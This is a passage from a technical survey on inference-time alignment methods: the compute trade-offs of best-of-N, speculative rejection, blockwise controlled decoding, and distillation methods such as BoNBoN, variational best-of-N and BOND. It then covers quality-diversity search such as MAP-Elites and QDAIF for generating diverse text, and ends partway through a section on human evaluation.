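Suppose, for illustration, that a PPO run takes as much computation as generating 10 million responses, and that scoring a response takes a tenth as much as generating it. With $N = 16$, each best-of-N query takes as much computation as $16 \times 1.1 = 17.6$ generations, compared with one for the trained model. The difference is 16.6 generations per query, so best-of-16 uses less computation overall if there are fewer than about $10{,}000{,}000 / 16.6$, or 600,000, queries.

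If training takes as much compute as $T$ generations, and scoring a sample takes a fraction $s$ of the compute for one generation, training breaks even with best-of-N after $T / (N(1+s) - 1)$ queries. The table uses the same assumed compute figures.

| $N$ | Cost per query, in generations | Break-even number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 2.9 million |
| 16 | 17.6 | 600,000 |
| 64 | 70.4 | 144,000 |
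| 1,000 | 1,100 | 9,100 |

A popular chatbot would pass all these thresholds quickly, while a team trying out a new reward model might never reach them. The calculation assumes that the two methods give equally good responses and that one training run is enough. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that developers often repeat the optimisation to test different settings. Five runs would raise the break-even point for $N = 16$ to about 3 million queries.

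Memory and waiting time matter as well as total computation. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, note that a larger $N$ hardly lengthens the wait if the samples run in parallel. But a graphics processor (GPU) must store intermediate results for every token of every unfinished response. In their tests, one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold 120 responses at once, so best-of-480 needed either four GPUs or four times as long on one. Sun and colleagues put practical values of $N$ between 4 and 128, and say that matching the best trained models may take an $N$ of 1,000 to 60,000.

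Best-of-N also delays the first word. A chatbot usually displays its answer as it writes, but with best-of-N it cannot display anything until all $N$ responses are complete and scored.

### Stopping weak samples early

Sun and colleagues found that a reward model's score for the opening of a response is correlated with its score for the whole. In one example they drew 1,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens without changing the result. Nobody knows that threshold in advance, so their method, speculative rejection, uses a relative one:

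1. Start far more responses than the GPU could hold at full length.
2. When memory is nearly full, score the unfinished responses.
3. Stop a fixed fraction of them, such as the lowest-scoring half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until every remaining response is complete, then return the one with the highest score.

For example, memory that holds 120 responses of 2,000 tokens can also hold 1,920 responses of 125 tokens. Stopping half of them leaves 960, which can grow to 250 tokens before memory is full again. After three more halvings, 120 responses reach their full length. By then the GPU has generated 720,000 tokens in total, less than a fifth of what best-of-1,920 would have needed.

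With the Llama-3-8B base model and a reward model based on Mistral 7B, Sun and colleagues found that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one. They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare each method's responses with those from best-of-120. Speculative rejection won 66% of comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%, averaged over three language models. But on Mistral-7B, speculative rejection won 69% and best-of-3,840 won 76%. The reward gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter responses left fewer chances to stop any partway through.

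Part of the measured saving may come from better software. The researchers wrote an efficient system for their own method but ran best-of-N with a standard library function, and they say its inefficiency partly explains one unexpectedly large speed-up. The method also relies on scores for unfinished text, although developers usually train reward models on complete responses. For example, it could reject a poem that depends on its last line before that line is written. And because the method aims to imitate a very large $N$ with less compute, it also reduces the compute needed to reach the point where the true reward starts to fall.

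### Giving hard prompts more samples

Best-of-N usually draws the same number of samples for every prompt, even when the first few responses are already good. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) instead divides a fixed budget of samples unequally over a batch of prompts. It first draws a few responses to each prompt and fits a smooth curve to their scores, which it uses to estimate how much each further sample is likely to raise the best score. It then assigns the remaining samples one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain. This greedy procedure is optimal for the estimated curves because the expected gain from each extra sample never rises as samples accumulate.

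In their worked example, two prompts share 50 samples. A response succeeds 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% of the time on the other. Splitting the samples evenly yields at least one success on an average of 1.72 of the two prompts. Drawing ten samples for each prompt and giving the remaining 30 to whichever has not yet succeeded raises the average to 1.87. Almost all of the improvement comes from the harder prompt, which often gets 40 samples instead of 25.

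Raman and colleagues tested 12 pairs of language and reward models on 50 batches of prompts. The adaptive method consistently beat an even split of the same budget, with win rates of up to 70% on some batches, and it remained competitive with even splits that used 20% more samples. That is a saving of about a sixth, far less than the saving reported for speculative rejection. However, the method is easy to add because it requires no training and uses two rounds of parallel sampling, which add little delay. An earlier method by Damani and colleagues trains a separate model to predict the gain from extra samples, and that model must be retrained when the language model or the budget changes.

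Sampling until a response passes a threshold also adapts to the prompt, but it can be slow on hard prompts if the draws run one after another. Beirami and colleagues suggest combining it with best-of-N to balance computation, reward and divergence, but leave the design to future work.

Like the stopping algorithm in the previous section, this method measures gains in proxy reward, so it cannot detect overoptimization.

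### Choosing block by block

Best-of-N discards a whole response even if its first half was excellent. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that chooses between partial responses instead. The model writes $K$ versions of the next block, perhaps 16 or 32 tokens long, and a *prefix scorer* picks the most promising one. The model then writes $K$ continuations of that block, and the process repeats until the response is complete. This generates about as much text as best-of-$K$, but the user can start reading once the first block is chosen.

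The prefix scorer is a network that predicts the final reward an unfinished response will get if the reference model writes the rest. The researchers compared two ways to train it. One fits every prediction to the final score of a complete sampled response. The other, CD-Q, fits the prediction at each token to the average of the scorer's own predictions one token later, and uses the real reward only at the end. Both leave the generator unchanged but require training the scorer.

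When the reward was the length of the response, CD-Q with $K = 6$ reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50, with roughly an eighth of the samples. Mudgal and colleagues describe the saving as up to tenfold. On helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summaries, where the reward is harder to predict, block-by-block selection beat several trained models but did not match best-of-N's trade-off between win rate and divergence. A likely reason is that the scorer was less accurate than the reward model, agreeing with human preferences on 63% of held-out helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, against 71%.

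*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure of success and finds a clearer advantage for blockwise selection. It scores each response on several objectives and reports the lowest reward among them. On 1,024 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, selection in blocks of 16 tokens with $K = 4$ did better than best-of-16 on complete responses. This comparison considers the number of samples but not the distance from the reference model, the measure on which Mudgal and colleagues found best-of-N ahead.

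Each choice of block can add up to $\log K - (K-1)/K$ nats to that distance, the same bound as for choosing once among $K$ complete responses. With $K = 6$, three blocks can add at most 2.9 nats, almost the same as the bound for best-of-50. A 200-token response in blocks of 16 has 13 blocks, which could add up to 12.5 nats. Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because the policies showed clear signs of overfitting beyond that. Larger blocks gave a better trade-off in their tests, but reduced the saving.

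*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies the amount of search across the blocks of a response, aiming for better responses with the same total compute.

### Training on the winners

All these methods still pay something extra on each query. Distillation removes that cost by fine-tuning a model so that one sample resembles the output of best-of-N. The simplest recipe draws $N$ responses to each training prompt, keeps the winner, and fine-tunes the model to make the winners more probable:

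$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_N}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_N$ is the best-of-N policy. Minimising the loss is the same as minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi)$, so the loss is lowest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_N$. Meta used this approach, often called rejection sampling, for its Llama 2 models in 2023, and Sun and colleagues credit it with a key role in aligning both Llama 2 and Llama 3.

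The plain version has done poorly on smaller models. Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the reference model and attributed this to inefficient use of data, since the model learns nothing from the $N-1$ losing responses. Amini and colleagues also found that the plain version gave a poor balance of reward and divergence.

Gui and colleagues, who had shown that best-of-N is nearly optimal on win rate, developed a recipe called BoNBoN that also uses the worst response in each batch. Since best-of-N weights a response at quantile $u$ by $N u^{N-1}$, the logarithm of the weight is higher for the best response than for the worst by $(N-1)(\log u_{\text{best}} - \log u_{\text{worst}})$. Averaged over many batches, the difference is

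$$g_N = (N-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right),$$

which is 1 for $N = 2$ and about 18 for $N = 8$. BoNBoN adds a term that pushes the model towards this gap:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)}{\pi(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)} - g_N\right)^2.$$

The full loss is a weighted sum of this gap term and the fine-tuning loss above. It includes the fine-tuning loss because a model can widen the gap by making both responses less likely, the worst more so than the best. When Gui and colleagues trained on the gap term alone, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses.

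They say the best-of-N policy minimizes both terms, but it doesn't quite minimize the gap term. That term pushes every pair toward the same gap, whereas best-of-N gives some pairs a much larger gap than others. The error is small for $N = 2$, where the exact minimum is a policy that weights responses by $e^{2u}$. Its win rate is 65.7%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2, and it stays slightly closer to the reference model.

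In experiments on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, BoNBoN achieved a better balance of win rate and divergence than DPO and IPO, which train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO and IPO models with win rates similar to BoNBoN's produced responses nearly twice as long as the reference model's. Gui and colleagues did not test PPO and leave open whether methods that draw new samples throughout training have an advantage over BoNBoN.

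### Turning best-of-N into a reward

Amini and colleagues reverse the direction of the KL divergence and minimise $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N)$. If each response is improbable, this amounts to maximising

$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log u(y)] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $u(y)$ is again the response's quantile. This is the standard reinforcement learning objective with $\log u$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. The researchers optimise it with PPO and call the method variational best-of-N.

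The logarithm penalizes bad responses more than it rewards excellent ones. Falling from the median to the 10th percentile lowers the reward by 1.61, while rising from the median to the top raises it by only 0.69. Like best-of-N, the reward depends only on how responses rank. Google DeepMind researchers, who arrived at the same reward, conjecture that these properties make it harder to exploit. Ranking limits the effect of a very large scoring error but cannot correct a wrong order, so a rain poem that gets ten undeserved points still ends up near the 100th percentile.

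Amini and colleagues estimate the quantiles before training by drawing responses from the reference model and counting how many score lower than a given response. In a test on film reviews, 250 samples per prompt gave estimates statistically indistinguishable from those based on 600. After this step, training took as long as ordinary PPO. Raising $N$ did not require more samples, because $N$ is only a number in the objective.

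The reward for the film reviews was the probability that a classifier gave to positive sentiment. The researchers pooled the trained models from four methods and kept those that no other model beat on both win rate and divergence. Variational best-of-N produced 50% of these models, DPO 42%, and PPO and BoNBoN 4% each. When the researchers used average reward instead of win rate, variational best-of-N again produced 50%, and PPO's share rose to 33%. On summaries, with $N = 100$, variational best-of-N clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures, which make a model favour its most likely words, and did about as well as PPO at higher ones. Actual best-of-N outperformed all the trained models in both tasks.

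Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, minimise both directions of the divergence together:

$$(1-\beta)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N),$$

where $\beta$ is now a weight between 0 and 1. The first part penalises the model for missing responses that best-of-N would return, but can leave it spread too widely. The second penalises responses that best-of-N would rarely return, but can make the model collapse onto a few. With equal weights, the model came close to best-of-N by both measures.

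BOND also avoids drawing large batches. Choosing the better of two best-of-2 winners is the same as best-of-4, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, keeps a slowly updated copy of the model, called the anchor, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw two responses from the anchor and one from the current model.
2. Train the current model to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses.
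3. Give the current model's own response a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both of the anchor's, and 0 otherwise.
4. Move the anchor's weights a small way towards the current model's.

The value $-\log 16$ makes the average reward for a median response equal to the correct value, the logarithm of its quantile. Such a response scores below both anchor samples a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log \tfrac{1}{2}$.

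The 2025 conference version of *BOND* compares J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, on Google's Gemma 7B. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given divergence. It also scored 54.2% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, against 45.4% for REINFORCE, and 31.2% against 26.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two methods differed by about one point on two other benchmarks. These results come from each method's best checkpoint, so they do not show how reliably a single run would match them. Google used J-BOND for several open models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1.

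The same paper reports that J-BOND outperformed a modified version of variational best-of-N, which used J-BOND's crude two-sample reward instead of the careful quantile estimates. The researchers made this change because sampling in advance becomes impractical with millions of prompts. At 200 samples each, a million prompts would require 200 million generations, twenty times the whole training budget in the break-even example.

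### Training a model for best-of-N

A developer who plans to use best-of-N may want a different model than a developer who plans to return a single sample. Suppose one model always writes rain poems at the 70th percentile, while another writes a superb poem one time in ten and a mediocre one otherwise. The first is better for single samples, but the second is better for best-of-16 with a good scorer, because 81% of its batches of 16 contain a superb poem.

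*InfAlign* (2024) accounts for the planned selection procedure during training. It applies that procedure to both the trained model and the reference model, and optimises how often the trained model's selected response wins, with a KL penalty. To do this, it converts each score to a measure of how the response ranks among the reference model's responses to that prompt, transforms the result to suit the procedure, and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the transformed reward.

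The transformation matters because a model trained to beat the best of $N$ reference responses gains little from making poor responses average. A response at quantile $u$ beats the best of $N$ with probability $u^N$. For $N = 4$, that probability is 6% at the median and 66% at the 90th percentile.

Training and selection can be combined even without such preparation. Mudgal and colleagues applied block-by-block selection to a model already trained with DPO, using a prefix scorer trained without that model. With $K = 8$, the combination matched the results of selection alone with $K = 32$ at a divergence of about 5 nats.

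### What distillation gives up

Distillation brings back much of what best-of-N was meant to avoid, because the developer needs access to the generator's weights and has to train them by gradient descent. Variational best-of-N and part of BOND are reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. A new reward model also requires another training run, whereas ordinary best-of-N can use it on the next query. Block-by-block selection is in between, since a new reward requires a new prefix scorer but a new generator may not. Mudgal and colleagues used their scorer with larger language models without retraining it, and it still performed about as well as best-of-N.

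Most of these recipes also fix $N$ before training, so a developer cannot raise it for a hard prompt or lower it after discovering that the reward model is unreliable. J-BOND has no fixed $N$, but the length of training plays the same role, so the developer still has to decide when to stop.

A network trained to imitate the results of best-of-N also matches it only approximately. The network can make a response more than $N$ times as likely, which the selection procedure itself rules out.

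## How does quality-diversity search work on text?

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by repeatedly altering them and keeping the changes that work. Researchers first used quality-diversity search on robots and neural networks, and language models later made it practical for text.

### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Evolutionary algorithms usually keep the solutions that come closest to a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that this often leads to dead ends, because the steps towards a goal do not always look like progress. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse.

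Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards only behaviour that differs from what the search has already produced. In a simulated maze, it found robot controllers that reached the goal in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded progress towards it. It also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further.

Novelty alone is a poor guide to writing, since a page of random letters may be as new as a good poem. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes a family of algorithms that also select for quality. They divide the possible behaviours into niches and look for the best solution in each, treating every niche as equally important. If each poetic form is a niche, for example, a haiku is compared only with other haikus.

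Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the poetry archive described earlier. The user chooses a quality score and one or more descriptors, such as form and tone, and divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Generate some starting solutions and place each in its cell, keeping only the highest-scoring one where several share a cell.
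2. Pick one of the stored solutions, the elites, at random.
3. Make an altered copy of it.
4. Score the copy, and measure its descriptors to find its cell.
5. Store the copy if the cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score. Otherwise discard the copy.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Every elite is equally likely to become a parent, whatever its score, so the search does not concentrate on the highest-scoring kind of solution. Some cells may stay empty because no solution fits them or because the search never finds one.

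The usual measure of success is the QD score, the sum of the elites' scores:

$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \max_{y \in C_i} r(y).$$

Here $C_1, \dots, C_s$ are the cells, and the maximum is over the solutions found so far. An empty cell contributes zero. If scores are positive, the total rises whenever the search fills an empty cell or improves an elite.

### Five steps on a small archive

For example, an archive of rain poems could have nine cells, one for each combination of form (haiku, limerick or free verse) and tone (sombre, wistful or cheerful). A judge scores each poem from 0 to 10. The archive starts with a sombre haiku scoring 6, a cheerful limerick scoring 5 and a wistful free-verse poem scoring 4, which add up to a QD score of 15.

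| Step | Parent (score) | New poem (score) | Score of current occupant | Result | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sombre haiku (6) | Wistful haiku (5) | Empty cell | Stored | 20 |
| 2 | Cheerful limerick (5) | Cheerful limerick (7) | 5 | Replaces occupant | 22 |
| 3 | Wistful free verse (4) | Sombre haiku (5) | 6 | Discarded | 22 |
| 4 | Cheerful limerick (7) | Cheerful free verse (3) | Empty cell | Stored | 25 |
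| 5 | Cheerful free verse (3) | Wistful free verse (6) | 4 | Replaces occupant | 27 |

Five of the nine cells now hold a poem:

| | Sombre | Wistful | Cheerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 6 | 5 | Empty |
| Limerick | Empty | Empty | 7 |
| Free verse | Empty | 6 | 3 |

Best-of-N on the same eight poems would return the cheerful limerick and discard the rest. The poem stored in step 4 had the lowest score of all, yet it became the parent of a poem that improved another cell. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites in an archive of neural networks, they similarly found that the lines of descent often passed through many different regions of the grid.

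The QD score has a weakness when the scores come from a reward model, because learned scores have no natural zero. Adding five points to every poem's score would leave all five decisions the same but raise the gain in QD score from 12 to 22, because each of the two newly filled cells would add five more points. The choice of zero can therefore change which of two methods looks better if one fills more cells and the other finds better poems for the cells it fills. If a poem's score is negative, filling an empty cell with it lowers the total.

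### Variation from a language model

MAP-Elites needs a way to alter a solution without ruining it. Random changes can work for a list of joint angles, but swapping random words in a poem usually makes it worse. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make the changes instead.

Their model had learned from programmers' edits to files on GitHub and the short messages describing each edit. To vary a program, the system gave the model the program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function". In one test, the researchers put five bugs into a short program. Conventional random mutation never fixed all five at once in 100,000 attempts, but a language model with 300 million parameters sometimes did. In their main experiment, the system started from one mediocre hand-written program and produced hundreds of thousands of working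 programs for simulated walking robots, a kind of program the model had not seen in pretraining.

The method in *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) needs no special training. It lists several elites in a prompt and has the model continue the pattern. Given three rain poems from the archive, the model writes a fourth that tends to share features with them. In a test with short strings of zeros and ones, three examples were enough for the model to produce valid new strings reliably. The number of new strings peaked at four examples, because with five the model more often copied one of them.

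This method shows the model good examples but not their scores or cells. *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Flageat and Cully, 2024) adds both. Every line of the prompt except the last gives an elite's score, descriptors and solution. The last line gives only a target score and target descriptors, and the model fills in a solution to match. The target score is about 20% above the best one in the prompt, and the target descriptors belong to an empty cell or to one chosen at random.

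Lim and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B on mathematical functions and robot control. The method beat standard MAP-Elites on the functions and was competitive on a simulated robot arm. Including the descriptors in the prompt was critical, and showing more elites always helped. The solutions were lists of whole numbers, and the researchers warn that the method can struggle when it is unclear how solutions relate to scores. A poem's quality is probably harder to infer from a few scored examples than the value of a simple function.

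With text, the search can also prompt a language model to write something that fits a particular cell. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward et al., 2026) keeps an archive of mathematics problems sorted by setting, such as environmental or scientific. It finds a setting with a low-scoring elite, takes a high-scoring problem from another setting and has a language model rewrite it to fit. In one case, a problem about fog covering a city became one about a fog experiment, with the same numbers and answer. *DéjàQ* rejects rewrites worded too much like the original, which would otherwise fill the archive with paraphrases. The same approach could turn a cheerful limerick into a sombre one.

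### Scoring quality within a cell

The quality score can come from a reward model, a checking program or a language model acting as a judge. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes a system that asks the judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a good example of what the user wanted. The system calculates the score from the log probabilities the judge gives to the two answers. Two poems that would both get a "yes" can therefore get different scores, so ties are less common.

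MAP-Elites compares scores only within a cell, which removes some of the biases that affect best-of-N. Learned scores tend to be higher for longer responses, for example, so best-of-N might almost never return a haiku. In an archive sorted by form, a haiku only has to outscore other haikus, so the length bias has little effect on which one is kept. This does not help with errors that vary within a cell. If the reward model overrates haikus containing "whisper", the archive will probably keep one of those.

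### Choosing the descriptors

A judge can supply descriptors the same way it scores quality, by answering whether a text is positive or negative, or a romance or a horror story. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used narrower cells near both ends of the scale because equal steps in the judge's log-probabilities did not correspond to equal changes in the text. The narrower cells matched human impressions better.

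Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, are another source. Meyerson and colleagues used embeddings to make gloomy quotations more cheerful with as little change as possible. Their archive had 30 cells in a row, covering increasing distances from the original quotation. Each cell held the most positive sentence found at that distance, according to a sentiment classifier, so the archive showed how positive the search could make the quotation with each amount of rewriting.

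Pugh and colleagues warn that the choice of descriptors affects how well the search works. Search is easiest when moving to new cells also tends to raise quality. This is true of a robot's final position in a maze, because a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. The descriptors that interest people usually lack this link to quality. Changing the number of legs does not by itself make a creature walk better, and changing the tone does not by itself make a poem better. On hard problems, unhelpful descriptors can keep the search from finding the best solutions. Pugh and colleagues found that driving the search with several sets of descriptors at once can help.

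### Learning descriptors from human judgements

People can often tell that two poems are alike without being able to say how. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turns such judgements into descriptors. An existing network converts each item into a long list of features, and a learned projection reduces the list to two numbers, the item's coordinates in the archive. An evaluator sees three items and judges whether the second or the third is more like the first, and these judgements train the projection.

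If the evaluator picks the second, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big),$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the items' coordinates, $D$ is the distance between two of them and $m$ is a fixed margin. For example, with $m = 1$, a distance of 2 to the similar item and 2.5 to the other gives a loss of 0.5. Training moves the items until the dissimilar one is at least one unit further away than the similar one, at which point the loss is zero.

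Judgements about the random solutions at the start may not apply to the better ones found later. The system therefore collects new judgements and updates the projection four times, at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search. After each update, it sorts the current solutions into the new cells.

Ding and colleagues first tested the method where they knew the right descriptors. One task was to find joint angles that would move a robot arm to every position it could reach, and a program simulated 1,000 human judgements from the arm's true positions. The solutions found during the search had a QD score of 72.5 out of 100, compared with 74.8 for MAP-Elites using the true positions as descriptors. Two alternatives scored lower, with 54.5 for learning the descriptors only once at the start and 53.0 for the best method without human judgements. The method's final archive scored only 56.4,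 so the search had found many solutions that the learned cells did not preserve. The method still beat both alternatives when the researchers reversed 20% of the judgements.

They then compared it with a form of best-of-N on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Both methods produced 2,000 images per prompt. Best-of-N kept the 400 that best matched the prompt according to an automatic score, while the archive had 400 cells. The average match was about the same (68.5 for the archive and 67.6 for best-of-N), but the archive's images were further apart on average (0.52 against 0.41). The distances came from the same model used to judge similarity during the search, which favours the archive. In a more independent test, human raters preferred the archive's images in 58% of comparisons and best-of-N's in 32%, and found the archive's more diverse in 67%.

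*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a similar method to learn descriptors from human judgements for MAP-Elites. Ding and colleagues did not test text, but researchers could apply the same procedure to text embeddings by asking people which of two poems is more like a third.

### Best-of-N in every cell

A simple way to fill an archive is to sample texts from the model without evolving them. Suppose the reference model writes 900 rain poems from one prompt, and the nine kinds are equally common. Sorting the poems into cells by kind gives about 100 candidates per cell, so keeping the best poem in each cell resembles running best-of-100 for each kind. What follows is inferred from how the algorithms work, not measured.

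If scores follow the same Gaussian distribution in each cell, the nine elites score 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. Best-of-900 would return only one poem, with an expected score 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The archive also contains that poem, since the highest-scoring poem overall is also the best in its cell.

The KL bound for best-of-N also applies within a cell, where best-of-100 adds at most $\log 100 - 0.99 = 3.6$ nats. If the user always picks the sombre haiku, restricting the output to that cell adds another $\log 9 = 2.2$ nats. The total is 5.8 nats, the same as the bound for best-of-900. If the user instead receives the elite of a randomly chosen cell, the bound is only 3.6 nats, because each kind of poem is as common as it was in the reference model.

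MAP-Elites differs from this because it creates new poems by varying its elites. Suppose three features each improve a poem, and each appears independently in one poem in a hundred. Only one poem in a million has all three, so the chance of finding one among 900 samples is less than one in a thousand. If each new poem is instead a variation on the best one so far, keeps its good features and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of gaining each missing feature, collecting all three takes about 180 variations. MAP-Elites would need more because it also varies the other elites, but far fewer than a million.

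Scoring errors can accumulate in the same way. If the reward model overrates the three features, the search collects them just as quickly. With the same number of evaluations, an archive can therefore reach higher true quality than best-of-N, or it can exploit the reward model's errors more than best-of-N does.

The prompts also change during the search. Best-of-N draws every sample from the reference model's distribution for the user's prompt, so it can make any response at most $N$ times as likely. A MAP-Elites system draws each new poem from the model's distribution for a prompt that contains earlier elites. A poem that the model would write once in a billion attempts from the original prompt may be quite likely after three similar poems. The output can therefore move far from what the reference model would normally write, even though the weights stay the same. The number of evaluations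 no longer limits this shift, so the best-of-N bound on KL divergence does not apply.

Generating variations of a parent poem can help most with rare kinds of poem. If the reference model writes a sombre limerick once in a thousand attempts, there is a 41% chance that 900 samples will contain none. Suppose 5% of variations on the cheerful limerick are sombre. If the search picks that limerick as the parent in one step out of nine, 900 steps will produce about five sombre limericks.

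Experiments support the idea that parents help, at least on the score being optimised. In Mouret and Clune's experiment on neural networks, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better solutions than random sampling that kept the best solution in each cell, with the same number of evaluations. In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment with quotations, the control generated 2,500 sentences from a fixed prompt containing the three original quotations, which amounts to about best-of-83 in each of 30 cells. Evolution with the same number of evaluations reached a higher QD score for all three quotations. But in the cells furthest from the original, it often produced repetitive text, such as one sentence of praise three times in a row. The sentiment classifier measured only positivity, so nothing in the search discouraged repetition.

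Mouret and Clune also say that their algorithm is unnecessary when someone can move directly from one cell to another. For a robot this is rarely possible, because nobody knows in advance which design will have a given height and weight. With text, a user can often ask for a sombre limerick about rain. Running best-of-100 with nine such prompts is simpler than evolution, and each cell then has the usual KL bound relative to its own prompt. Evolution is more useful when the model often fails to follow the request, when good responses take several rounds of improvement, or when the cells come from learned descriptors that nobody can put into words.

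### Elites with lucky scores

A response that is scored too high can do more harm in quality-diversity search than in best-of-N, where it affects only one answer. It can hold its cell in the archive for the rest of the search, keeping out better responses, and its faults can carry over into new responses generated from it.

Suppose a judge's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of one point, and a poem worth 5 gets a lucky 8. A new poem worth 7 will score above 8 only 16% of the time, so it will probably lose to the worse poem. Scoring elites again and averaging the results reduces this problem. If three more scores for the old poem average 5, its average falls to 5.75, and the new poem replaces it 89% of the time. The extra scores use part of the budget, so a system might re-score only elites that have held their cells for a long time or often serve as parents.

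Scoring a text again corrects only errors that vary between attempts. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a poem it overrates will stay overrated. Catching that kind of error requires a second score from a different reward model, a judge with differently worded instructions, or a person.

*DéjàQ* uses several of these precautions in its archive of mathematics problems, though mainly because its scores go out of date as the model trains. A problem scores highest when the model solves it about half the time, and training changes how often the model solves it. Stored scores therefore decay over time, and the system re-estimates them whenever a problem comes up in training. It also picks heavily rewritten problems less often as parents and regularly resets a small share of cells to clean problems from the original dataset, so that mistakes do not spread.

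Röpke and colleagues measured how often the problems had mistakes, using GPT-5 mini to check the answers. Rewriting 200 problems ten times in a row, without selection, did not significantly raise the share of flawed ones, so rewriting alone did not seem to build up errors. However, chains that broke down completely ended early, which lowered the measured rate.

Selecting high-scoring problems helped filter out flawed ones with the original model, but with the trained models, higher-scoring problems were more likely to be flawed. The researchers suspect that a stronger model finds fewer valid problems of the right difficulty, so flawed ones make up a larger share of those with high scores. A flawed problem can score well if the model happens to give its stored answer about half the time, and re-estimating the score would not reveal the mistake.

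## What have experiments with archives of text found?

In most published experiments, quality-diversity search reaches a higher QD score than sampling the same number of texts from a fixed prompt. The evidence that people prefer the resulting texts is weaker, largely because the model that guides the search usually grades the results too. Searches that evolve computer programs avoid much of this problem when another program can check the score.

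### Opinions and stories

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reported the founding experiment, using a method that later papers call QDAIF. The researchers first tried it on opinions about eating vegetables and on short stories about a spy and a politician. A generator with 13 billion parameters wrote 2,000 texts per run, and the researchers repeated each run with five random seeds. They sorted the opinions into 20 cells, from negative to positive. They sorted the stories into 20 cells from horror to romance, 20 cells from tragic to happy endings, or a ten-by-ten grid combining both scales.

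A second language model, the judge, gave each text a quality score between 0 and 1, so the highest possible QD score was 20 for the 20-cell archives and 100 for the grid. The judge also assigned each text to a cell, and the cells covered very different ranges of scores. In the 20-cell archives, the top cell covered only judge scores between 0.995 and 1, while one near the middle covered 0.2 to 0.5.

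The researchers compared QDAIF with four simpler methods that used the same generator and the same number of texts. They differed in which examples the generator saw in its prompt:

- The fixed prompt always contained the same three hand-written examples.
- The shuffled prompt contained those examples in random order.
- Random search drew examples from everything generated so far.
- The quality-only search drew them from the 100 highest-scoring texts so far.

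QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all four other methods in every test, and averaged 84 out of 100 on the grid. The quality-only search was not significantly better than the fixed prompt, and on story genre it was often worse. Its later texts tended to repeat the same phrases and style. In two of the four tests, QDAIF tended to find a higher-scoring best text than the quality-only search, which fits Lehman and Stanley's argument that aiming straight at a goal can lead to dead ends. On the grid, however, the quality-only search more often had the best single story.

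The researchers also tried fine-tuning the generator on the archive's best texts during the search. Repeated fine-tuning lowered the QD score on the grid from 84 to 79 at best, probably because the model overfitted to those texts and produced fewer new ones.

Generating 2,000 texts in a run takes as much computation as generating the texts for 125 best-of-16 queries, and the judge must also evaluate every text. That may be reasonable for a collection many people will use, but it is a lot for one person who wants a short story.

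### What human readers thought

Six readers, all co-authors or colleagues, rated a sample of the texts on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. For each method and subject, they saw five texts spread across the archive from the run with the median QD score. They also sorted the texts into three categories, such as horror, romance or neither.

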